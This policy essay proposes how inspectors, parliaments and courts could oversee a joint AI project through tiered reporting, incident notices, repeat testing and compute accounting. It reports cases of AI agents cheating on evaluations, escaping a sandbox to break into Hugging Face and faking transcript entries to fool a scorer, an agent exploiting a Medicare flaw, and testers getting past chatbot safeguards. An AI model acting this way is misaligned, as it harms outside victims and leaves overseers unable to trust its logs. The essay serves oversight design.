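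McMahon said this ignorance kept Congress from knowing what it had bought with the more than $3 billion it had put into atomic weapons. The defence budget for 1949 was $15.6 billion, and members were debating a 65,000-ton aircraft carrier and an air force of 70 groups. A large stockpile might have made some of that unnecessary, while a small one might have called for more. The committee also couldn't judge whether the commission was doing a good job, since most of the commission's work was making weapons. According to an FBI memo filed with the speech, McMahon put it more bluntly in a private conversation, complaining of pouring money down a rat hole. Nobody can say whether knowing the size of the stockpile would have changed any particular vote, but it was relevant to nearly all of them.

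McMahon distinguished the number of atomic bombs from their design, much as one can distinguish a finding from its hazardous detail. He wanted the design to stay completely secret. He pointed out that newspapers had printed how many B-36 bombers the country was building, though nobody would publish the aircraft's exact design. He still didn't conclude that the government should publish the number of bombs. Rivals would learn how much effort they needed to catch up, and a low figure might encourage an aggressor. The government did not officially reveal the current size of the arsenal until May 2010, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

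The founders of a joint AI project could avoid the committee's first problem by listing the findings that the project must deliver to each parliament, whether or not anyone asks. If the project has only a general duty to keep members informed, cautious members can stay ignorant, and the project's managers have no reason to press the information on them. Ferguson's problem is harder, and nine parliaments would have it. Part of each finding has to be short and harmless enough for a committee member to repeat in open debate, or the rest of the parliament will have to trust the committee when it votes.

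### Full reports and public versions

Two existing sets of rules divide what AI companies report into a fuller version and a public one. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory must give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a model report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must explain how the developer tested for severe risks, what it found and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The developer may leave out whatever would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

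The most useful provision for a joint project requires signatories to include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and to supply more if the AI Office asks. A developer that follows the rule can't show only its most reassuring transcripts. But the AI Office has to trust that the developer chose the samples at random, so inspectors at a joint project should draw the samples themselves.

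The AI Office gets the report unredacted, except for anything national security law requires the developer to remove. A company might have to remove a paragraph or two, but a joint project could have to remove most of its report, because American officials would probably classify much of what it learned.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, starts from the public version. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it has to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, with their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact what it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and it must keep the unredacted information for five years. (Both regimes also set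 deadlines for reporting incidents.)

The duty to justify redactions would help parliamentarians. In the power company example, a note such as "two paragraphs removed on an unrepaired flaw in commercial software" is far more useful to them than a black bar, because they can ask whether the manufacturer has fixed the flaw and object if the paragraphs are still missing a year later.

SB 53 doesn't require the developer to send the unredacted text to anyone. The text is available if the state's attorney general, who enforces the law, brings a case, but until then nobody outside the company checks whether a redaction was necessary. Large developers do have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, every three months unless they agree on another schedule. A joint project would need a rule like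 that, because it might spend months using its best model for research without releasing it.

Combining the two regimes would give inspectors an unredacted report and parliamentarians a copy with every gap labelled. Five US senators requested a similar format in August 2026, when they asked the administration about its restrictions on advanced models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that they wanted an unclassified reply "with a classified annex if necessary". With an annex, readers without clearance at least know that some material has been withheld from them.

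### Tests with classified questions

In nuclear matters, the test method may be as sensitive as the output, because a list of good test questions would show which parts of building a weapon the experts consider difficult.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test the company's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic doesn't publish the results, and doesn't know them in full. According to its system card for the Claude 4 models (2025), the NNSA gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance. The public knows a little about one product of the work, a filter that separates worrying conversations on nuclear subjects from harmless ones, which Anthropic said was 96% accurate in preliminary tests.

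The government's testers hold the questions and answers, while the developer that has to fix the model gets little more than the finding. This can work if the finding leads to a safeguard that others can test, but this arrangement prevents anyone outside the two organisations from judging whether the questions were hard enough.

A joint project would have an extra difficulty with tests of what a model knows about nuclear weapons. Of the nine founders in Forethought's plan, only the United States and the United Kingdom have such weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to help other states acquire any. Inspectors from the other seven founders therefore couldn't see the questions or the hazardous answers. They would have to accept a finding from American and British colleagues, perhaps only a statement that the model did or didn't cross an agreed threshold. Extending this arrangement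 to the other tests would be a mistake, because an inspector from Japan or Germany can examine a cyberattack on a copied network without that legal obstacle.

### What happened at CAISSI

The US government has a civilian office for testing AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its tasks from June 2025 included leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. As a civilian body, it could share its findings with the public and other researchers.

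In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented a new executive order on testing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter and adds that the centre kept testing models internally. In November 2026, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre was still not publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

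The new testing process is also secret. CBS News reported in September that the White House had finished a voluntary framework for it in August but had not released it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). After the group Protect Democracy sued for the records, the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

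CAISSI still publishes some of its work. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using a model (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Anyone can therefore read how the centre thinks testers should measure uplift, but not what it has found in recent models, which a legislator would usually rather know.

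There is a case for more secrecy. As models become better at cyberattacks, an official assessment of what each can do might help an attacker choose which one to use. Some people also told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and money. It needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

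The British counterpart, however, has continued to publish findings, including some about American models. In December 2026, UK AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved its hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network, and that the newer model took just over five hours without human help. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also reports that the network had no human defenders and that the models ran without the usual safeguards against helping with attacks. UK AISI called the result a lower bound on what the models can do. A parliamentarian could use all of this, and none of it explains how to carry out an attack, so it is hard to see why a similar announcement from CAISSI would be too dangerous.

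Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal obligation to listen to the centre's findings, which may be a bigger problem than its silence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the centre seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government restricted the model in 2026, apparently with little effect on the decision.

An inspectorate for a joint project would face similar pressure, probably first from the United States, the dominant member. The treaty could require inspectors to send their findings directly to all nine parliaments, and require the project's board to answer those findings in writing before it votes on deployment. A government could still pressure its own nationals in the inspectorate, but it couldn't stop the reports by instructing one office.

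### Who chooses the tests

A project that writes its own summaries can mislead overseers without stating anything false. It could run the power company test five times, with 40 attempts each time, and report only the lowest score. If the model's true success rate is 35%, the lowest of five scores will average about 26%. The project could also give the model one hour per attempt instead of ten, or choose tests that it expects the model to fail.

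Current practice at AI companies offers little protection against this. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluators said there are no standards for what test reports include or leave out. Companies publish test results when they release a model, but often give few details of how they got them.

Overseers could order or repeat tests themselves instead of relying on the project's tests. The EU's AI Office, for example, can evaluate a company's model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the company's documents aren't enough to show that it complies with the AI Act.

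The US Congress got its own test in 2026, after Senator Maggie Hassan asked its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), how people could misuse commercial AI tools. GAO investigators covertly tried to plan attacks with Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, using two of the tools to plan a bombing and two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. They got usable information from each in less than 12 hours, after finding ways past its safeguards. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that outside experts then confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. The published report includes these findings but omits the prompts, the recipes and which model produced which plan.

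This is close to the three-layer split, and it shows that a parliament's own auditors can carry it out. The evidence is limited. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, Anthropic said the GAO had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms, and the GAO agreed. OpenAI asked where the details in the plans had come from, a fair question because the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience. Readers of the finding alone couldn't tell how much the chatbots had added.

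The GAO could work covertly because anyone can open an account with a chatbot. Outsiders couldn't open accounts with a secret project, so the treaty would have to give inspectors the right to run tests on the project's machines.

Inspectors wouldn't need to repeat every test. Suppose the project reports 50 tests and 5 of the results are misleading. Inspectors who repeat 10 tests chosen at random have a 69% chance of including at least one with a misleading result. If they repeat 20, the chance rises to 93%. This works only if repeating a misleading test exposes the problem, which it may not if the model recognises tests and behaves well both times.

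Random checks also can't catch a test that the project left out of its report. The project should record each test in a register before running it, including the task, the time limit and the number of attempts. The inspectors could then ask about any registered test with no reported result. In the example of the five runs, they would find four results missing from the summary.

Time is likely to be the tightest limit on repeat tests. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the test that GPT-6.2 Astra solved in five hours. Outside evaluators often get much less than five months. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, had agreed to five business days of testing GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four. Inspectors who arrive without their own tests will end up using the project's, so they need a stock of finished tests that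 the project hasn't seen. They also need guaranteed time to test each major model before the members vote on deploying it.

Parliamentarians should also be able to order tests, but not design them. Otherwise the project and the inspectors alone decide which dangers to measure. A committee in The Hague might ask whether the model could shut down a port, and the inspectors would design tasks to test this, run them and report the result. Each parliament could make a few such requests a year. If the inspectors' result differs from the project's, the committee should get both figures and the conditions of each test, since the difference may come from a longer time limit rather than dishonesty.

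## What should overseers be told when something goes wrong, and how soon?

The project can't choose when an incident happens, as it can with a capability test. The people who first notice an incident may have caused it, and they probably won't understand it for the first few hours.

A complete incident record has five parts, which become available at different times:

- First notice: what seems to have happened, when, and who may be affected.
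- Severity rating: a level on a scale that everyone agreed on beforehand.
- Raw logs: the automatic records of what the model, the safeguards and the staff did.
- Cause analysis: why it happened, and why nothing stopped it sooner.
- Corrective action: what the project has changed, and when it will finish the rest.

| | Parliamentarians | Judges | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | Within days, for serious incidents | At once, if the project has broken a court order | Within a day, for every incident |
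| Severity rating | Yes, and any later change | Rarely | Yes, with the power to change it |
| Raw logs | No | The disputed entries | All of them, on the project's premises |
| Cause analysis | The findings, and what remains unknown | If liability depends on the cause | In full, with the means to do their own |
| Corrective action | Yes, with dates | Whatever affects the case | Yes, and a test of whether it works |

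Inspectors need to hear about harmless incidents too, because a similar one may do harm later. Parliamentarians would soon stop reading if they received every notice, so they should be told about the serious incidents and given a count of the rest.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. It ran tens of thousands of agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) and gave each a specified flaw to exploit. Many of the tasks were impossible, and some agents looked for ways to cheat. They got out of their test environment through Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI had connected to the environment. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

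OpenAI's technical report contains a list of earlier warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cyber evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, staff found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July.

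Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, and its staff found the connection a day later. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI had logs and alerts two weeks before the attack, but the people who saw them didn't pass on how serious they were. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board in early July. The company now plans fixed triggers, based on severity, for escalating this kind of behaviour. A joint project should have such triggers from the start, and they should alert inspectors as well as managers. We can't know whether an inspector who saw the June alert would have stopped the tests, but an inspector would have had no deadline to meet and could have asked about it.

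### Six days on site

Three outside researchers then investigated at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Two work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They wrongly expected the scorer to check their transcripts for cheating, so they also researched how to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that an agent had successfully faked, and these fakes were all small, obvious tests.

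That last finding should especially worry overseers, because inspectors can't rely on the raw logs if agents can alter them. The project should therefore write its logs to a system the models can't reach, and inspectors should check that it does.

The investigators read transcripts that included the models' reasoning, talked to nine OpenAI researchers and used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing for their analysis. But limits on their access left some important questions open.

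They could not query the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted after the incident. They could study what it had done, but they couldn't change the circumstances and see whether it would do the same again, or something worse. Encrypting the model was a sensible way to contain it, but it also kept them from using the best evidence. A joint project could contain a model and still let inspectors test it by keeping a sealed copy that they may run on an isolated machine.

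They also couldn't access OpenAI's infrastructure data directly and had to ask for it. For the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a set of 1,196, most of them new. The investigators estimate that they ended up with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. This depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and a less willing host could have refused to provide more than the first 285 transcripts.

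OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the message boards in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, of OpenAI's investigation and of its planned repairs. Of the five parts of an incident record, the investigators examined the logs and some of the causes, but nobody independent checked the corrective action.

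Finally, there was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. They caught the analysis agents making mistakes and judging the attackers too charitably, and they couldn't rule out that the analysis agents had lied. Inspectors of a joint project should have an analysis model from a different developer ready in advance.

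OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that some of their judgement calls in drafting took account of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, which inspectors with a legal right of entry wouldn't have to consider.

Shortly before the investigation began, METR had proposed doing such work in stages. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a narrow first investigation could establish the basic facts quickly. A later one would look for root causes, which would require investigators to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Agreeing on access beforehand would also save time. OpenAI and the investigators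 reached their agreement on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had made the connection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists faster work after incidents as one benefit of already having outside evaluators inside a developer.

### The Medicare files

The victim of the Hugging Face attack noticed it. In June 2026 another OpenAI agent was supposed to use public statistics to look up how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When it couldn't get the data it needed, it found a flaw in the statistics service of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened files that weren't public. It saw no individual patient records.

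OpenAI discovered this in mid-August and told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that the company used an address meant for anyone who finds a security flaw, and signed off with "Best". The prime minister complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that revealed delays in Canberra as well.

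OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

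Most incidents inside a secret project would be more like this one than like the attack on Hugging Face, because no outsider could notice them. The case also shows that someone has to be available to receive a notice, so each member state should name an office that answers at any hour and knows which minister, agency and parliamentary committee to call.

### Two channels for nuclear incidents

The nuclear industry has had separate public and restricted channels for decades. The public one is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Events with no safety significance are rated level 0, below the scale.

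National officials rate an event by three criteria and use the highest result:

1. Harm to people and the environment, which can reach level 7. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only two events at that level.
2. Damage to radiological barriers inside the plant, which can reach level 5.
3. Failure of "defence in depth", the layers of protection that should prevent an accident, which can reach level 3.

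The third criterion lets regulators rate an event even if it hurt nobody. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, with only a thin inner lining still holding. No radiation escaped, and American regulators rated the event at level 3. States are expected to share reports of events at level 2 or above within about a day, along with lesser ones that attract international attention.

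The same two agencies run the restricted channel, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS). It dates from around 1980 and holds several thousand reports from more than 30 countries. Each report describes the event in detail, assesses its importance for safety, and gives the causes, corrective action and lessons for other plants. Regulators, plant operators and other approved specialists can read the reports, but the public and journalists can't. Every few years the agencies publish a summary of the main lessons.

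The two channels together cover most of an incident record. The first notice and the severity rating go through INES, and the cause analysis and the corrective action go through the IRS. The raw logs stay with the plant and its national regulator.

Two reporting channels can draw out more information than one, because people write with their readers in mind. If every report were public, an engineer would have good reason to leave out the embarrassing chain of small errors, which other plants most need to know about. With only a confidential channel, a government could hide a serious accident from the public. When both exist, the public rating can be short and the restricted report can be frank. Inspectors can also compare the two and ask why an event has a public level 2 rating but no restricted report, or the reverse.

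The IAEA says it restricts access to the reports so that specialists will be open with each other, but nobody has tested how many reports would be lost if they were made public. Even with restricted access, states don't report everything. They file fewer than a hundred reports a year for more than 400 reactors, and they choose which events to include. A joint project should make reporting compulsory and let inspectors, rather than the project, decide how each event is rated.

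INES would also need new criteria for an AI project. The equivalents of its current ones might be harm outside the project, loss of control over a model or its weights, and failure of safeguards. The takeover of Artifactory would have received a rating under the third criterion when staff discovered it on 5 July, six days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Legal deadlines

Several governments have already set deadlines for AI incidents, and an American court has a much stricter rule for breaches of its orders.

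| Rule | First report | When the clock starts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | Discovery of the incident | The state publishes anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred | The state can ask for more |
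| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer learns that its model was involved | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Immediately | The government discovers the breach | A written account of the facts, the changes made and what will happen to the information collected |

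OpenAI took almost four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare files, which is longer than any of these rules allows. But California's law probably wouldn't have applied even if the agency had been in California. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Under a definition like that, a joint project could have a long series of near misses and report none of them.

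The EU's structure is the best of the four for a joint project because overseers can learn of a serious breach before the developer has finished investigating it. The developer has five days to report the breach, and then months to work out the cause.

The surveillance court, which meets in secret to approve spying for intelligence purposes, is the closest precedent for reporting problems to judges. Its rules require the government to report its own violations, because only the government appears before it. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the National Security Agency had been checking new phone records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers. Only 1,935 of those numbers met the court's standard. In March the judge required the agency to get the court's approval for its searches case by case, except in emergencies.

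This is about as much as a judge could hope for from a duty to report, yet the report still came late. The checks had been going on since 2006. The duty to report "immediately" began only when somebody at the Justice Department found out, and the court had no inspectors of its own who could have found out sooner.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

A joint project with nine Western and Asian founders would also need a way to warn non-member states. If one of its AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, somebody would have to tell China quickly that this wasn't an attack.

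The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House didn't define an incident. VOA (2026) reported that in mid-November the channel still wasn't operating and warnings depended on direct contact between senior officials.

The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary afterwards described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In his reported remarks, he did not mention the channel starting work. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* judged that there was no major breakthrough.

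Even a working line might carry little useful information. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that neither government gets the information it would need to send. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and the accord that companies signed at the White House in September sets no deadlines. In China, several agencies share the job of supervising AI, and some lack technical staff.

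Nuclear states had a similar gap until 1986. After the explosion at Chernobyl, the Soviet Union made no announcement for two days, until workers at a Swedish plant had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention that requires states to notify others of an accident if a release could reach another country and matter for radiation safety there. The convention at least specifies what triggers the duty to notify, which the AI channel doesn't yet do.

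### Are fast notices too often wrong?

Early notices tend to contain mistakes. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) told the public that the attack had involved a "pre-release model", which sounded like a product about to be released. A week later it explained that the model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. The first notice also said the agents were trying to obtain the test solutions, but METR concluded a month later that they were mostly trying to understand the scorer. Japanese authorities first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4, then raised the rating to 5 after about a week and to 7 after a month.

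In a joint project, if a first notice wrongly blamed a Korean engineer or wrongly suggested that a member state had stolen the weights, a correction might not repair the damage.

But the errors in these examples are about causes, motives and scale, which a first notice can leave blank and still be useful. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face admitted that it didn't know which model was behind the attack or whether customer data was affected, but it still advised its users to replace their access tokens. Four days later, staff at the two companies compared stolen credentials and worked out that they were investigating the same incident. That would probably have taken longer if Hugging Face had waited to disclose the attack until it understood everything.

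The project should report what it has observed, mark the severity rating as provisional, and send every correction to everyone who received the original. It should face a penalty for sending the first notice late, but not for an honest error in it.

### Do reporting duties discourage looking?

A harder worry to answer is that if the reporting deadline runs from when the project discovers an incident, the project can avoid triggering it by not looking for incidents.

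Suppose that reporting an incident causes a project 10 units of embarrassment, and that it suffers 50 if somebody else exposes the incident first. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected embarrassment from not looking is 5, less than the 10 from reporting, so the project is better off not looking. If inspectors raise the chance to 30%, the expected embarrassment rises to 15, and the project is better off looking. (This leaves out the benefit of fixing the problem, which a careful project would count.) In the Medicare case, the chance of exposure seems to have been close to zero.

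Looking for incidents is also expensive. Information Age reported that in October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. A company that expected a fine for each incident it found might well have searched less.

American aviation found a partial remedy. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. A year later NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names, and the FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

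A joint project could copy the waiver for staff and managers who report promptly. Employees who go over their managers' heads need a different kind of protection. The project would also need three rules that aviation doesn't have. The reporting deadline should run from the first alert, not from when the project concludes that an incident has occurred. Every alert should go into a register that the project can't edit, so that inspectors can pick some at random and ask how the project handled them. The project should also have to search its logs at set intervals, and inspectors should check the search. Even then, a project that builds weak monitors will register few alerts, so inspectors should sometimes stage an incident and see whether anyone notices.

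### One incident, day by day

Suppose that agents under test at the project's Dutch data centre get past a network filter at 03:00 on a Monday. They read appointment records on the server of a hospital in Spain, which isn't a member of the project. A Dutch court had ordered the project to keep the model running these agents off outside networks until the court had decided a case. The project rates incidents on a seven-level scale like INES, the scale used for nuclear events.

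| When | What happens | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 03:00 | A monitor raises an alert. The system copies the logs to storage that the agents can't reach. | The inspectors' duty officer sees the alert in the register |
| Monday, 09:00 | Staff confirm that the agents reached an outside server. They stop the test and seal a copy of the model. | The project's managers and the duty officer |
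| By Tuesday, 03:00 | The project sends its first notice, with a provisional level 2 and no cause. | Inspectors; the hospital and the Spanish government, with the details they need to close the hole; the court, in writing |
| By Thursday, 03:00 | The project sends a one-page version without technical details. | A committee in each of the nine parliaments |
| Friday | Inspectors start work on site with the full logs and the sealed model. | |
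| Day 12 | Inspectors find that the agents also copied an administrator's password, and raise the rating to level 3. | Everyone who received the first notice, within a day |
| Day 28 | The project sends an update on the cause. | Inspectors in full, committees in a paragraph |
| Day 60 | The project completes its cause analysis, and inspectors add their own view of it. | Engineers at the project's other sites, through a restricted channel; committees get the findings and a list of what is still unknown |
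| Day 90 | Inspectors repeat the attack on the repaired filter. | Committees and the court learn whether it held |

The 24-hour limit comes from nuclear practice, the 72 hours from New York, and the four-week update and the 60 days from the EU code, although the EU counts its 60 days from when the incident is resolved. The other times are guesses at what inspectors could manage. The hospital hears two days before the parliaments do because only the hospital can change its passwords.

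If staff had found by Monday noon that the traffic was a permitted software update, they would have closed the entry in the register and written down why. No parliament would have heard about it, but an inspector might have picked that entry a month later and asked to see the log.

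## How can the use of computing power be checked without exposing the research?

A compute log covers everything the project's chips do, including work that never sets off an alarm and so never appears in the incident records. Inspectors could use it to find an undeclared training run. But a detailed log also comes close to describing the research, so inspectors should read the full log at the data centre and take away only totals, including the amount of computing they couldn't explain. Parliamentarians need totals by purpose, and judges need the entries for a disputed run.

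### From chip-hours to code

A log can contain anything from a single number to the code of every job. These are possible entries for a site with 100,000 chips over 90 days:

| Level of detail | Possible entry | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 216 million chip-hours | The size of the project |
| Totals by purpose | Training 60%, experiments 25%, serving users 15% | Its priorities, and perhaps when to expect the next model |
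| Jobs | 60,000 chips on one job from 3 March to 20 April | How big the runs are, how often they fail and how many small experiments come before a large run |
| Measurements | Power, network traffic and speed of each job | How efficiently the engineers use the chips, and hints about the model's architecture |
| Contents | Code, training data, settings and saved copies of the weights | The research methods and the model itself |

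*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, separates declarations of which chips an organisation owns from declarations of how it uses them. Declarations of use are much more sensitive, because they contain the weights and algorithms. Declarations of ownership would list data centres, which an enemy could use to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union took a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

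An inspector's sensors could also be used to spy on the research. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites experiments in which observers worked out a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic field or its memory traffic. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the owner of the data centre examine a random sample of the sensors for hidden functions.

### When a fifth of the computing is missing

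Suppose inspectors count 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and estimate that the project achieved 40% of that over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). The chips then performed about

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

The project's declared runs add up to 2.5 × 10^26 operations, which leaves 0.6 × 10^26, about a fifth of the total, unexplained. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations, so the unexplained operations could have trained three models of that size.

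There are several innocent explanations, and inspectors could check them in roughly this order:

1. Some chips may have been off. Power readings and repair records would show this. If a tenth of the chips stood idle throughout, the expected total drops to 2.8 × 10^26 and half the gap disappears.
2. Runs may have crashed. Engineers restart a crashed run from the last saved copy of the model and lose the work since then. The log shows each restart.
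3. The project may have left out small experiments, each too minor to declare. The log should list them.
4. The chips may have done some calculations twice. To save memory, training software often throws away intermediate results and computes them again later. The hardware performs these operations twice, but the declaration counts them once. Repeating the whole first half of each training step (the "forward pass") adds about a third, which would turn 2.5 × 10^26 into 3.3 × 10^26 and more than close the gap. The training code shows whether the software does this.
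5. The declared runs may have been slow. Inspectors can re-run a short piece of one on the same chips and time it.

If a gap remains, inspectors can compare the log with the power readings for each server. If a server was busy at a time when the log has no entry for it, they can ask the engineers on duty what it was running.

The 40% utilisation figure is the least reliable number in the calculation. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the kind of work, the hardware and the software. If the true figure in the example is 32%, the declared work accounts for all the computation. If it is 50%, which they consider common in training, the gap grows to 1.4 × 10^26 operations. A project that achieved 40% could therefore claim 32% and hide enough computation to train GPT-4 three times. An honest project with inefficient software could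 also appear to be cheating.

One of Baker and colleagues' remedies is to estimate how many chip-hours the declared runs should have taken if the project used its chips about as well as good engineers could. At 40% utilization, the runs should have taken 174 million of the 216 million chip-hours, so the project has to account for the other 42 million. This method produces false alarms when a project is merely inefficient, and Baker and colleagues suggest offering such a project technical help. False alarms would be fairly easy to resolve at a joint project, because the engineers who could explain a slow job work in the same building.

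### How the IAEA counts plutonium

The IAEA has kept accounts of this kind since the 1970s. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty sign an agreement modelled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The accounts work as follows:

1. The state divides its plants into "material balance areas", where it can measure everything that enters or leaves.
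2. It records every change and reports it within 30 days of the end of the month.
3. At intervals the operator measures all the material in the area.
4. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records and take their own measurements.
5. For each area, they state how much material is unaccounted for, and how accurate that figure is.

The calculation is

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock.

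If an area starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should hold 90 kg. If the operator measures 89.6 kg, then 0.4 kg is unaccounted for. That gap means very little if the measurement error is 0.5 kg, but it needs an explanation if the error is 0.1 kg.

A large nuclear plant's plutonium accounts almost never balance exactly. By 1994, about 70 kg of plutonium had collected inside the equipment of a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan, where inspectors couldn't measure it precisely. A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a 1% measurement error could be out by 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, therefore backs up the accounts with seals and surveillance. A joint AI project should do the same for its accounts of computing power.

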